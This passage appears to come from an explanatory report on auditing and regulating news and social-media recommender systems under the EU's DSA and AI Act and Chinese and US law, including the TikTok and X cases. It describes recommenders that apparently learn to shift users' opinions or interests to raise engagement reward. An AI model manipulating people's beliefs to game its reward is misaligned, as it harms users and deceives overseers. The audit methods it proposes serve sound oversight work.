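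### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need five kinds of evidence to tell whether a feed steers its users, and the company holds most of that evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function and current weights | Whether an opinion or a political label earns reward | What the system has learned to do for clicks |
| Horizon, including A/B tests and retraining | How late an effect can still count | Whether the feed exploits late effects |
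| Logs of items shown, items passed over and predicted clicks | Whether the feed gives up clicks now | Why it does so |
| The same users' opinions, surveyed several times | Whether opinions moved | What moved them |
| A randomly chosen group with a different feed | Whether the feed moved them | Whether training selected for the effect |

With access to the training system, the auditor could fill one of these gaps by retraining a copy of the recommender with γ = 0, so that it ignored later clicks, and having both versions rank items for the same logged requests. If they made the same choices, the long horizon would have produced no visible strategy. If the original differed mainly by choosing right-wing articles for left-leaning readers in their second week, the auditor would have found something like the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, although exploration could explain some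 of the differences.

Testing for an opinion target is simpler. The auditor takes two articles with the same predicted engagement, one for the tram and one against, and checks whether the feed consistently ranks one higher. Changing only an article's political label is quicker, but it can miss a model that infers the stance from the text. The auditor should also ask which surveys, labels or opinion estimates the company uses to choose between versions of the recommender, because that choice can introduce an opinion target that isn't in the reward.

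### Test accounts, published code and researchers' data

Outsiders often study recommenders with test accounts, which are run by programs that follow a script of clicks. These accounts can reveal a lot about a learned strategy, because a recommender responds to recorded behaviour and so should treat a scripted account much like a person with the same record. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, scripted left-wing accounts would have received the same run of right-wing articles as the simulated users.

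That run alone would not show why those articles appeared in the feed. Test accounts also have no opinions to change, and a platform may recognise and block them.

Published code can reveal a crude opinion target if the published part includes it. The code shows much less about what a trained model has learned or what the company's servers run, as with X's releases.

AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) argued that outside researchers had much less information than the other parties involved. Article 40 of the DSA, the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, gives eligible researchers access to public data from very large platforms. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study certain risks to society. The internal data matter more for an audit of steering, because public posts don't show what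 Dana saw or what the feed passed over.

Access has come slowly. The Decoder reported that in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate data access for researchers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, X has since promised free access to public data and will stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape it. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board that advises on the Act had called the plan insufficient.

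### How EU law treats the two cases

The DSA covers services that spread what their users post. Dana's news app would fall outside it if it showed only articles by its own journalists. The strictest duties apply to very large platforms. These have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The table applies four of the Act's articles to the two cases.

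| Article | Duty | Influence learned for engagement | Opinion target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the recommender's main parameters | Probably no breach if the platform lists engagement | Breach if the platform leaves out an important target |
| 38 | Offer a feed without profiling | Gives users a way out | Stops personal targeting, but not a slant shown to everyone |
| 34 | Assess serious risks at least once a year | Breach if the platform doesn't examine the risk properly | Same |
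| 35 | Take effective measures against those risks | Breach if the measures don't work | Same |

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language" (DSA Observatory, *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*, 2024). The law firm Freshfields interprets the article as not requiring platforms to list every parameter or publish individual weights. To prove that a platform had hidden a goal of changing users' opinions, a regulator would have to compare the public explanation with the reward function.

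Article 38 gives users the right to a feed without profiling, but this offers limited protection against an operator that wants to change their opinions. In the weighted-average model, an operator could do best by showing everyone the same favourable articles, which requires no profile. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's request to exempt its shop from the duty to offer such a feed.

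Articles 34 and 35 have the widest reach. They cover risks including harm to elections, civic discourse and mental well-being. Prighter's *Article 34*, a copy of the text, lists recommender design among the factors a platform must consider. The Commission can show that the company failed to look for a foreseeable risk or did too little about it, without having to prove that anyone's opinion changed or that the company intended it. Unlike outside researchers, the Commission can also require the company to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender.

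### The cases against TikTok and X

The Commission has begun to use these articles against engagement ranking itself. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Act. When users show interest in videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the feed recommends more of them, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. An official quoted by mitk.am called it the first case to deal directly with the engagement-based model.

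The Commission found that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than explicit choices such as pressing the "not interested" button. That removes much of the benefit such a button has in Shirali's model. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* lists the changes the Commission wants, including relying more on stated preferences, no longer using viewing time as a signal, and regularly testing the algorithm.

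TikTok already uses what it calls dispersion models to break up runs of similar videos. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out that TikTok didn't state in its 2025 risk report how much repetition these models allow. To support its claim that the remaining risk was only medium, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. But dispersion applies to videos that follow the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether users still get five sad videos in a row. A useful test would count such runs before and after a change to the models.

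The changes would make the feed more responsive to what people say they want, but they don't limit the period over which the system maximizes reward. A system rewarded over several months for avoiding "not interested" taps could still increase its reward by changing what users are interested in.

The case also does not address political opinions. Asked about radicalisation, an official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* reports that TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok can respond before the Commission decides, and if the final decision goes against it, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

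Two other sets of findings in 2026 concerned compulsive use. In February the Commission drew on internal data and documents to object to TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personalised recommendations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes similar findings against Meta in July. These cases concern the features that keep people watching, so a remedy could reduce a feed's influence just by reducing the time users spend on it.

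The European Commission's investigation of X is more closely related to politics. In January 2026, the Commission widened its December 2023 case to cover all the serious risks of X's recommender, including the announced switch to one based on Grok. The Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act among those at issue. The Decoder linked the switch to the strong bias found in newer versions of Grok. Such a bias could skew what X shows, but the recommender would be trained to change users' views only if X also rewarded it for doing so. In December 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still described the Grok investigation as a test of whether the Commission can enforce the law.

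### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use certain subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whatever the size of the company. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

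A change of opinion is therefore not enough. If the app persuaded Dana to support the tram by showing her only favourable articles, all of them accurate, a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm and might not be able to prove deception. The regulator would have a stronger case against the feed that keeps a student awake to sell energy drinks, if it damages the student's health.

If the reward function included a target for users' opinions, that would be good evidence of purpose. If it rewarded engagement instead, the company could argue that it only wanted clicks. Recital 29 of the EU AI Act states that a provider need not have intended the harm, but this doesn't settle whether a strategy that a system found by trial and error counts as "purposefully manipulative". A regulator would need the system's logs to show what technique it used, and a comparison group to show that the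 technique changed people's decisions.

The DSA's broader duties still apply alongside the Act. Recital 118 refers to very large platforms' obligation to assess how their algorithms contribute to risk, and that assessment has no test for individual harm as strict as the ban's.

### China and the United States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Services must let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels used to target them. Providers whose algorithms could shape public opinion must register them with the authorities and submit a self-assessment.

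The rules also forbid providers from using algorithms to manipulate search results or lists of trending topics to influence public opinion. Yet they require providers to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy". A company could therefore break the law by steering users towards opinions of its own choosing, even though it must favour the official line. A provider can favour that line by promoting approved content to everyone without measuring whether anyone comes to agree with it, so the slant doesn't prove that Chollet's loop is running.

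The United States has no federal law like the DSA, and the First Amendment limits what such a law could do. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority expressly left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

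On this reasoning, changing opinions deliberately may be better protected than changing them by accident. An operator that promotes the tram because it believes in it resembles a newspaper with an editorial line. A feed that maximises clicks, and changes opinions only to get more clicks, expresses nobody's view, so a state might have more room to regulate it. Neither point is settled for a recommender that tracks each user's opinions and adapts to them.

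The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so a company might face a case if it advertised a neutral feed while rewarding its recommender for changing users' political opinions. Investigators would need internal records showing what the recommender was rewarded for, and evidence that the claim of neutrality mattered to consumers. A case would be harder to bring if the recommender had learned to change opinions as a way to get more clicks, because the company might not have known this when it described the feed.
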